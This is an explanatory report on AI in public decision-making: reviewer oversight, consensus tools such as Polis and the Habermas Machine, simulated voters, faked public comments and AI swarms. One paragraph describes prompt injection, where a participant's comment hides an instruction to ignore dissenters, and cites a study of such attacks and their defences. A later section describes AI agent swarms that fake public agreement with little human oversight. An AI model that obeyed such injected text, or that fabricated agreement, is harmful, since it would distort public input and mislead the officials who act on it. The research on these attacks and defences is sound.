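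None of these duties applies yet, because the postponement the Commission proposed has become law. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles.

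### Remedies and their evidence

If Ines writes down her decision before she sees the software's recommendation, the recommendation can't anchor her, and the agency can see how often she changes her mind afterward. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

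Ines could do this properly for about 30 cases a day. For the rest, her first view would be a guess. She might also put less effort into forming a first view if she knew the software would give its own answer next. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

**Seeing the best case for each option** would suit judgment calls like those in the Anthropic trial, though nobody tested it there. In a related 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 60 percent of the time without help, and 88 percent after two AI models had argued for opposite answers. Some of this gain came from information, because the models could quote the story. The questions also had correct answers, so the study can't show whether a debate helps people decide according to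 their own priorities.

Two arguments take longer to read than one, and they can make a clear case look balanced. Seeing both sides would help Ines most when a claim depends on how to interpret a rule, and least when it depends on whether a payslip is genuine.

It is a warning sign if reviewers almost never override the software, but a higher override rate doesn't prove that oversight works. Suppose the software gets 380 of 400 cases right and a reviewer reverses eight of its decisions. If all eight were wrong, accuracy rises from 95 to 97 percent. If all eight were right, it falls to 93. The override rate is 2 percent either way, so an auditor has to re-examine a sample of cases to tell the difference.

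Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The agency would have to use invented claimants, so that nobody was wrongly refused, and mix in correct recommendations to see how many Ines wrongly changed. It would also need many cases, because if she caught 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85 percent. The method works only for clear errors, so the agency would learn little about how she handles judgment calls.

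An audit can be misused too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that measures of their behaviour can stop being useful once they become targets. If Ines's bonus depended on her override rate, she could reach the target by reversing cases at random.

Of these remedies, recording a view first has the most direct evidence that it reduces overreliance, but only an audit would let the agency check whether its own reviewers are catching mistakes. If Ines missed most of the planted errors, the agency should give her fewer cases before giving her more training, because training would not let her phone an employer in 72 seconds.

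## How consensus-finding systems produce a group position

Consensus-finding systems are software that collects many opinions and combines them into one or more statements meant to express what the group thinks. A benefit claim can be checked against the rules, but a city that asks 10,000 residents how to regulate taxis has nothing similar to check its answer against, because what the residents want as a group depends partly on how their replies are combined.

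The designers of these systems are trying to ease what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is hard to do three things at once: include everyone, count everyone equally and have everyone think carefully about the issue. A national vote can include everyone equally, but voters may give the question little thought. A citizens' assembly gives a small, randomly chosen group time to deliberate, or exchange reasons before making a collective decision, but it leaves out nearly everyone else.

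### Polis

Polis is open-source software that lets thousands of people respond to each other's opinions. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, who all worked for the organisations that develop it, describe the process:

1. An organiser sets the question and may write a few statements to get people started.
2. Participants see other people's statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own, but they can't reply to anyone.
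3. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.
4. It turns the table into a two-dimensional map that places people with similar votes near each other.
5. It divides the people on the map into two to five clusters, using the number that separates them best.
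6. It ranks statements by their support across the clusters.

People write every statement, and the original system uses no language model. But organisers decide whom to invite and how to word the question, and moderators can reject statements. The software also influences what people vote on by favouring statements that are new, popular or useful for placing people on the map. The map is easy to misread. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* explains that the map's axes do not stand for any particular statement.

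To rank statements, Polis first estimates the support for each one within each cluster. If *V* people in cluster *g* voted on a statement and *A* of them agreed, the estimate is

*P*(*g*) = (1 + *A*) / (2 + *V*).

The added 1 and 2 prevent a statement whose only vote is favourable from scoring 100 percent. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the clusters. A statement needs support in every cluster to get a high score, because one low estimate lowers the product.

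Suppose 100 people form a cluster of 80 and a cluster of 20, and everyone votes on statements X and Y.

| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in the cluster of 80 | 75 (94%) | 52 (65%) |
| Agree in the cluster of 20 | 5 (25%) | 13 (65%) |
| Total support | 80% | 65% |
| Product of the two shares | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Product with Polis's adjustment | 0.25 | 0.41 |

X wins a simple vote, and Y wins on Polis's measure. Either result could be the better one to act on. If X would close a school that only the smaller cluster uses, its 80 percent support is a poor reason to go ahead. There is less reason to give 20 people as much weight as 80 if the statements are about the colour of the buses.

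The result also depends on how many clusters the software finds. Suppose it splits the 80 people into three clusters, each with the same rates of support as before. Ignoring the small adjustment, X now scores 0.21 (0.9375³ × 0.25) and Y scores 0.18 (0.65⁴), so X takes the lead even though nobody has changed a vote.

An organiser could instead rank statements by their support in the cluster that supports them least, which would put Y ahead in both cases. *Polis Deliberation Mirror*, a page built from a March 2026 exercise with 62 participants, reports this figure alongside overall support. Its leading statement, that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, had 94 percent support overall and 88 percent in the least supportive of three clusters.

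### Uber in Taiwan

In 2015 the facilitators of vTaiwan, a process for involving the public in new regulation, used Polis to ask how Taiwan should treat Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements, which left 98. Of the participants, 1,238 cast enough votes to be counted in the results.

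The participants formed one cluster that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. The clusters disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both strongly supported requiring drivers to have liability insurance. Wording also affected agreement. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi service could improve.

Polis revealed agreement that a yes-or-no poll on Uber would have missed. But its score does not record how much people care about a statement or why they agree with it, and a statement can score well because it avoids the hard part of the dispute. People can all want insured drivers and still disagree about whether Uber should operate. The map's two dimensions also captured only about 28 percent of the variation in votes in the Uber consultation, and the software drew the clusters from those two dimensions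 alone.

vTaiwan's process moves from Polis to face-to-face discussion and eventually to law. Small and colleagues write that Polis has directly affected legislation. Even so, broad support for insurance leaves officials to decide how much cover to require and what to do about drivers who don't have it.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only find agreement on statements that somebody has written. The Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind, writes new ones. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*, tested it on groups of about five people:

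1. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what she wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which candidates the group sees.
5. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
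6. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The system drafts revised statements, and the participants rank those as well.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The participants never talk to each other. They see only some of the drafts, so if the second model's prediction of someone's preferences is wrong, she may never see the statement she would have liked best. Tessler and colleagues warn in their later paper that this could happen more often to people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

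The drafts can contain ideas that nobody in the group had. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without penalties. The model introduced this proposal, which none of the participants had suggested, though they were free to reject it.

Designers also choose the voting rule. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and selects the one that beats every other, if there is one. Suppose three of five participants would rate statement A at 6 out of 7 and statement B at 5, while the other two would rate A at 1 and B at 5. A wins by three votes to two. B would win by 25 to 20 if the system added up the ratings, and it would also win if the system judged each statement by its lowest rating.

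Rankings don't record how strongly people feel, which matters in this example. But adding up ratings assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates. The Schulze method also prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

### What the experiments found

The experiments had 5,734 participants in total, all adults living in the UK. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals and had no critiques to work from. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator.

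Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques seem to have helped. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised winner to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have done so only because they had put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques, then compared statements the machine had generated with and without them. Participants ranked the statements generated with the critiques higher.

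Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person joining the larger side of a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such change in every five groups. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

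Groups that read each other's opinions without a mediator showed no such change. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The benefit may therefore come from a good mediator's statement, whether a person or a machine writes it. The machine's advantage would then be that it can write one in seconds.

Tessler and colleagues also used a model that turns text into numbers to estimate how far each statement leaned towards the majority or the minority. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. Participants' own views shifted more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

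These results are compatible, because a statement can concede more to the minority while members of the minority still change their minds. The weight places each statement on a single scale between agreement and disagreement, so it can't show whether the statement kept the minority's reasons or the one demand its members cared about most.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the 5,734 participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, the researchers recruited 200 people who reflected the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Only these 200 were a representative sample, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as one.

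Participants used the Habermas Machine to discuss nine issues over three weekly one-hour sessions. Groups again became less divided. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that views shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the issues. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change.

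The machine's statements could have caused these shifts if they leaned towards one side. The researchers found no significant relationship between the statements' slant and the direction in which people moved, but their measure could miss a subtler influence, such as which arguments a statement left out. The assembly also had no comparison group without the machine.

It also lacked the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear, and the machine does not check facts. A misinformed group could therefore produce a statement that is popular but wrong. At a 2025 event described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Michael Henry Tessler accepted that the method is "minimally deliberative".

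### From five people to a thousand

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine only on small groups. In their 2026 paper, they warn that a system that had to satisfy a much larger group might produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten results. Residents could inspect the statement at every level.

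This would be easier to check than one summary of 1,000 opinions, but dividing people among tables can distort the result. If each step simply followed a majority of six out of ten, a position could win with the support of 216 (6 × 6 × 6) of the 1,000 residents. The Habermas Machine looks for compromises, so it should do better. But whoever assigns people to tables would still have some influence over the outcome, as people who draw electoral districts do.

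### Generative social choice

On some issues, such as abortion, a statement that everyone in a group accepts might have almost no content. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore produce a short list of statements, each representing a share of the population.

Their method asks a language model to do two jobs. Given a person's written opinions, it predicts how well any statement would express her view. Given a group of people, it writes a statement that would score well with a chosen number of them. For 100 people and five statements, an idealised version works like this:

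1. The model writes the statement that appeals most to some group of 20, meaning that the 20th-highest score is as high as possible.
2. The system assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it best and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the process with the remaining 80, and continues until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues prove that this kind of process guarantees what they call balanced justified representation. Let *n* be the number of people and *k* the number of statements, each assigned to about *n*/*k* people. Let *u*ᵢ(*α*) measure how well statement *α* expresses person *i*'s view, and let *ω*(*i*) be the statement assigned to her. The guarantee is that there is no group *S* of at least *n*/*k* people, no possible statement *α* and no score *θ* for which

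*u*ᵢ(*α*) ≥ *θ* and *u*ᵢ(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for every *i* in *S*.

A group big enough to deserve a statement cannot be left out completely if its members agree on one. For example, if 20 of the 100 people would all give the same statement at least 4 points, at least one of them must receive a statement she scores at 4 or more.

To prove this, suppose 20 such people exist, and consider the round in which the system first assigns a statement to one of them. None of the 20 had a statement when that round began, so the model could have written the one they agree on. It chose a statement whose 20th-highest score was at least as high. Everyone who received that statement therefore gave it at least 4 points, including the member of the group.

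The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, which makes it much stronger than a fair choice from a fixed list. But the other 19 people could all receive statements they dislike, and a group of 19 that agrees on everything is guaranteed nothing because it is below the threshold. Whoever sets the number of statements therefore decides how large a minority has to be to be covered. With ten statements instead of five, a group of ten would be large enough.

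The proof also assumes that the model always predicts perfectly and writes the best possible statement. Real models do neither, so Fish and colleagues test those abilities separately. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), proves guarantees for models that are only approximately right, and limits the total length of the list instead of fixing the number of statements.

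In a pilot on abortion policy, the system turned the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements. The researchers then recruited another 100 people and matched an equal number to each statement. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

The result suggests that five statements can cover most people's opinions, even on a divisive subject. The participants may still have disagreed with each other, since a person could fully agree with the statement that represents her view and strongly object to the other four. A legislature would learn which positions people hold, but would still have to choose a policy.

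### Newer systems

Designers have started to combine these methods. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes Recursive Public, a project that built on vTaiwan. It used Polis to collect people's priorities for AI policy and a language model to summarise and group their arguments. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions and use them to support public discussion.

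In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents take part in deliberations for their users. An agent interviews its user, writes an opinion for her, and can propose and rank group statements while she is away. At the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations. Of 91 users with an agent on the site's own system, only eight had revised an opinion their agent had submitted. The others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or may never have checked them.

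Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the opinions from ten of these deliberations. They wanted statements that the agents would recognise as their own (representative) and that a policymaker could draft from (actionable). They concluded that designers have to trade one against the other. Naming a deadline or a responsible agency makes a statement more actionable, but gives people something to object to.

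The trade-off is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Two AI judges estimated how often each method's statement would represent an agent's user better than a plain AI summary. They also rated how actionable the statements were, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Preferred to the plain summary | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and rank statements | 62% (OpenAI judge), 93% (Anthropic judge) | 2.2, 1.5 |
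| One model writes a statement, with instructions to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Both judges rated the specific statements much more actionable. But the OpenAI model rated them far less representative, while the Anthropic model gave the two kinds of statement only slightly different scores for representativeness. Asking the users themselves would be a better test.

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, use predicted agreement to teach people to find consensus. A student drafts a policy, such as a new minimum wage, and a model predicts how much each of 90 people interviewed earlier would support it. She can listen to clips from their interviews, revise her draft and see how the predictions change. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the interviewees' reasons wrote statements that acknowledged more points of view than did those who saw only the level of support.

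The predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 percent of the time, but the interviewees gave positions only on the two original proposals, not on the students' revisions. A student who keeps editing until the score rises may be finding a real compromise or wording that the model scores too highly.

### What public bodies have done with the results

Governments mostly use AI to organise what people say, and seldom to write a position for them. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, published in July 2026, covers 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. In Cambridge, UK, the council used residents' replies to draft five design principles for the city's northern neighbourhoods, then asked residents to comment on the draft. Software analysed the comments and generated a report. The council's consultation team estimated that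 this halved the analysis time, but the estimate does not measure the report's accuracy.

In April 2025, facilitators of a three-day community dialogue in Derry, Northern Ireland, used a tool called Echo to transcribe conversations, pick out topics and draft reports. Polis has been used on a much larger scale in Finland, where it helped map the views of more than 18,000 people in a nationwide consultation, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation.

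California asked residents about AI policy in 2026 through Engaged California, a programme partly inspired by Taiwan's. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* reports that the state planned to hold live forums for a smaller, representative group later in the year. These forums could correct for self-selection online. The measures of agreement cannot, because Polis's consensus score, the Habermas Machine's ratings and the guarantee in generative social choice cover only the people whose opinions the system has. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, a system may report broad agreement about AI partly because it lacks their opinions.

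The OECD finds that AI cannot repair the weak connection between public participation and policy. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. A faster or fairer summary of public opinion doesn't oblige a minister to act on it. By contrast, Mehr Demokratie's *'Your voice has been heard'* reports that after a Dutch citizens' assembly made 82 recommendations, the government met its members in May 2026 and said it would carry out at least half of them and decide on another quarter later. Participants can hold the government to that commitment, whether or not software helped them reach agreement.

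## Predicted voters and manufactured agreement

Consensus-finding systems start with opinions that participants gave. But a government or campaign can present agreement that nobody reached, by predicting what people would say or by inventing people who say it. People have argued for about a century over whether leaders may produce the agreement they need.

### The manufacture and engineering of consent

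In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that people act on "the pictures in our heads" because they can't see most of what governments deal with. Whoever supplies the pictures can shape what the public accepts. Lippmann called this the manufacture of consent, and thought that psychology and mass media were making it much more effective. He wanted independent bureaus of experts to give officials reliable facts, and did not recommend manufacturing more consent. Ordinary citizens, who could not master every issue, would mostly judge whether officials had followed a sound procedure.

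In his 1947 essay "The Engineering of Consent", Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations industry, recommended that leaders engineer public consent. He advised them to study the public, set a goal, choose themes that appeal to people's motives and stage events that newspapers will report. He saw this as part of democracy, an exercise of "the freedom to persuade and suggest", and argued that leaders often cannot wait until everyone understands an issue. He also warned that demagogues could use the same methods, and said that engineering consent should never replace education.

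Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky took Lippmann's phrase for the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988). They argued that, even without a censor, American news media tend to build support for government and business because of who owns them, who advertises in them and which official sources reporters depend on. Their evidence is about what the media published, so it can't show how many readers were persuaded.

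All these writers were concerned with influence over what real people think. AI makes it easier to present agreement without first influencing anyone. Engineered consensus is agreement produced, predicted or displayed by a system built to yield it. It is sincere if people really hold the view, simulated if a model estimates that they would, and fake if somebody invents the supporters.

### Training a stand-in for a voter

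In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would train a software agent to vote on individual policies. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested how well language models could predict people's policy choices. They used data from 267 volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

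1. The researchers randomly divided the volunteers in half.
2. For each choice made by someone in the first half, they wrote a short text giving the person's age, sex, education, location and political views, and the policy he or she preferred.
3. They trained language models further on these texts.
4. They gave the models descriptions of people in the other half and had them predict those people's choices.

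Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 77 percent of the time, and three others about 70 percent. The models usually did better than a rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They were also 65 to 77 percent accurate at predicting choices between two policies from the same candidate, where that rule is no help.

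In the main test, the model had no data on a person's earlier choices, so two people with the same description would get the same vote. The researchers' name for such an agent, "digital twin", suggests something more personal. When they also used some of each person's own choices, the estimates of what the whole group wanted improved further. The predictions were also unstable in some tests, where more than three in ten changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

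Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained AI stand-ins on records of UK groups working with an AI mediator much like the Habermas Machine. Given a person's opinion and a draft group statement, the stand-in had to write the critique that the person would have written. They argue that a good representative need not use the person's own words, as long as the group ends up with a statement the person would value just as highly.

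By this standard the trained stand-ins did well. Even when they wrote every critique, people's estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. But another model made those estimates, and nobody asked the people themselves. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual critiques, so a stand-in could omit such an objection without affecting the result. In one case, a participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model's critique only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance, while the larger model's critique raised the objection. Jarrett and colleagues intend such stand-ins for simulating decision procedures, not for replacing human accountability.

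### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers can also simulate a whole survey. They write a backstory for each imaginary respondent, often from a real person's age, race, education and politics, and ask a language model to answer as that person would. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported that GPT-3's answers resembled those of many American subgroups.

James Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT came close to the average answers in a major US election survey, but its answers varied less than real respondents' did, and the relationships between them were often wrong. Results also changed with the wording of the prompt and from one month to the next.

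Models predict people's answers better when they have more information about each person. Also in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which correctly predicted about 69 percent of their answers to a standard social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81 percent of their own earlier answers, so no model could have been expected to score much higher than 81 percent.

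Accuracy also differs between groups. All six models that Gudiño and colleagues tested predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people better than others. But Gudiño and colleagues note that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, using different models and questions, found the closest match with young, low-income moderates who had not finished high school. If the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task, no standard correction will remove it. Newer models may be more accurate overall, but their remaining errors could still fall more heavily on some groups.

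### How an accurate model can reverse a vote

Suppose 520 of 1,000 citizens favour a measure. A model misclassifies a tenth of the supporters, 52 people, as opponents and classifies every opponent correctly. Its predictions are right for 94.8 percent of the citizens, but it predicts 468 votes in favour and 532 against, so the measure fails.

Let *s* be the true share of supporters, *a* the share of supporters the model misreads and *b* the share of opponents it misreads. Predicted support is

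*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*.

The table compares this model with two others.

| Supporters misread | Opponents misread | People read correctly | Predicted support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 of 520 | 0 of 480 | 948 | 468 | Fails |
| 21 of 520 | 0 of 480 | 979 | 499 | Fails |
| 156 of 520 | 144 of 480 | 700 | 508 | Passes |

The least accurate model is the only one that gets the result right, because its errors on the two sides nearly cancel. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to whether predicted votes would produce the right decision, especially in a close vote. Adding more stand-ins does not help if they all share one model's errors. Similarly, two analysts who follow the same AI agent may agree without checking each other.

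Officials could correct the total by asking a random sample of citizens how they would vote. If the sample showed that the model misread a tenth of supporters and no opponents, they could divide 468 by 0.9 to recover the true total of 520. Predictions could then make a small survey more precise. But this would be a better poll rather than an election, and the 52 misread supporters would still have stand-ins voting against their wishes.

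People can also attack the model through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction to it in ordinary text. For example, a participant's comment on prisons might include an instruction to ignore everyone who disagrees. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from a 2023 UK deliberation to study how such attacks can amplify some views, suppress others or redirect a consensus statement. He also tested defences, including software that detects injections and training that makes models more resistant to them.

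### The case for predicted votes

Advocates note that nobody can study every bill, so voters choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies. Someone who likes one party's tax plan and another's transport plan has to give up one of them. Gudiño and colleagues argue that personal agents could let citizens choose policies individually without having to read everything. Each citizen would control her own agent, and competition between suppliers would make it harder for any one company to manipulate the results.

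Elected representatives also misjudge voters. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed American politicians in 2012 and 2014 and found that those in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Lazar and Manuali oppose using language models in formal democratic decisions, but they accept that politicians often represent people poorly and that agents that worked well could follow voters' preferences more faithfully, and they think such agents are worth experimenting with.

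This is a strong case for giving politicians better estimates of what people want, but a weaker one for counting those estimates as votes. Voters can question a representative and remove her for a bad decision, but citizens who don't know how their agents voted can't correct them. Predicting someone's choice correctly is also not the same as having their permission, as with patients who can't speak for themselves.

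An agent could instead draft a vote for the citizen to approve. This would preserve her authority if she read the draft, but few of Habermolt's users revised what their agents wrote. Gudiño and colleagues themselves say language models are not ready for full use in such a system.

### Fake public comments

Faking public support does not require advanced AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

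Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments to the FCC, about 49 cents each. It hired companies to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards. But Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that those recruiters made up comments and used real people's names without their consent. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million comments under fake names, and another 1.6 million came from an unknown source.

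About 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality and 8.5 million opposed it, so the FCC could learn almost nothing from a simple count. Ryan Singel of Stanford University examined about 800,000 comments that were not duplicates or form letters and found that 99.7 percent opposed repealing the net neutrality rules, but the FCC repealed them anyway.

Singel's method depended on fake comments repeating the same text. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier observed that investigators had caught the fraud because it was fairly crude, and predicted that AI would produce convincing comments in large numbers.

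A recent case in southern California partly fits that prediction. In June 2025, the region's air quality board voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. Government Technology reports that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that calls its product an AI-powered advocacy platform. According to a campaigners' statement in CleanTechnica, *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026), the agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers, and at least three said they had not written the comments.

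Those denials suggest that some comments were false, but they don't show how many. If a resident asked the platform to word her objection, the opinion was still hers. Planning Magazine is more cautious about AI's role and writes that a platform "may have helped generate" the emails. It is also unclear whether the comments changed any board member's vote.

Older methods of faking public support also still work. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that found sham comments, some in the names of dead people, among nearly 12,000 supporting a US retirement-plan rule. Until September 2026, people could also inflate the comment count shown on the US government's website without using any names. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone attaching a file could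 say that it represented up to 999,999 people. In their test, the displayed count for one proposal rose from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000.

None of this should matter much in law. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US agencies do not have to consider how many comments they receive, and that the law is more concerned with the substance of the arguments. But large numbers attract press coverage and can help officials justify a decision. Documents from the broadband campaign described this as its aim. Large numbers of fake comments can also hide the few comments that would improve a rule.

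### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a more ambitious kind of fabrication. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older bot networks were often detectable because they posted similar messages at similar times, but a swarm could give each account its own style, interests and schedule.

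One danger is synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. Suppose 80 of the 200 members of a neighbourhood forum support a new road. An operator who adds 41 fake supporters turns a 40 percent minority into an apparent majority of 121 out of 241. Members who take their neighbours' views as a guide may then change their own, which would make the agreement partly real.

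Agreement is good evidence only if people reach it somewhat independently. If *n* people estimate something and their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is about as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten. If one operator writes all 1,000 messages, the correlation is close to 1, and they are worth about as much as one message.

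Much of the paper is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues separate observed trends from what may happen. The table also draws on the cases above.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Companies and individuals can fake public comments by the million | Observed in 2017, without modern AI |
| Campaigns use AI platforms to produce comments | Reported in California, with the number of false ones unknown |
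| Deepfakes appear in election campaigns | Observed in 2024 in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US |
| AI lets propagandists publish more without losing credibility | Found in one state-backed campaign |
| Autonomous swarms run influence campaigns at scale | No clear evidence by October 2026 |
| Swarms change public opinion or election results | Forecast |

The fifth row comes from *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026). They expect people working with AI to run such campaigns before fully autonomous swarms do. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because an effective swarm would be hard to detect.

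There is better reason to doubt the size of the effect. On Twitter in 2016, one percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to posts from Russia's main influence operation, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI makes messages easier to write and adapt, but an operator still has to get people to read them. The persuasion experiments found that conversations with chatbots can change opinions, but the participants were paid to take part.

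A swarm might also mislead officials without persuading the public. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn that journalists and policymakers who treat social media as a measure of public opinion could mistake fake agreement among people online for the view of a whole country. Only 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025.

### Proof of personhood, disclosure and random selection

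| Defence | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | One operator posing as thousands of people | Hijacked accounts, and real people paid to post |
| Disclosure | Hidden sponsors and AI use, where people obey the rules | Operators who lie |
| Random selection | Floods of comments from volunteers and fake accounts | People who refuse to take part, or let AI answer for them |

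**Proof of personhood** means showing that an account belongs to a real person, ideally one with no other account. A name and address are not enough, since many of the fake net neutrality comments carried real ones. Stronger checks can exclude the millions of people who lack identity documents, and biometric scans raise privacy risks. Dissidents and whistleblowers may also need anonymity. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously. This would protect them from other users, but they would still have to trust whoever runs the check.

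An agency can also contact some of the people whose names appear on comments, as the California regulator did. If 5 percent of 20,000 comments were false, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false comment. Finding one would be a reason to check many more. The calculation assumes that everyone contacted replies honestly, but no one will reply from an invented address.

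Disclosure rules can require campaigns to reveal who paid for them and how they obtained each person's permission. This is more useful than a label saying only that AI helped write a comment. Learning for Sustainability's *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation* points out that people may use AI to translate their views or put them in language that officials will take seriously. The resulting comments can be good evidence of what those people think, but they would carry the same label as comments written for people who don't exist. The operator of a swarm would also leave the label off.

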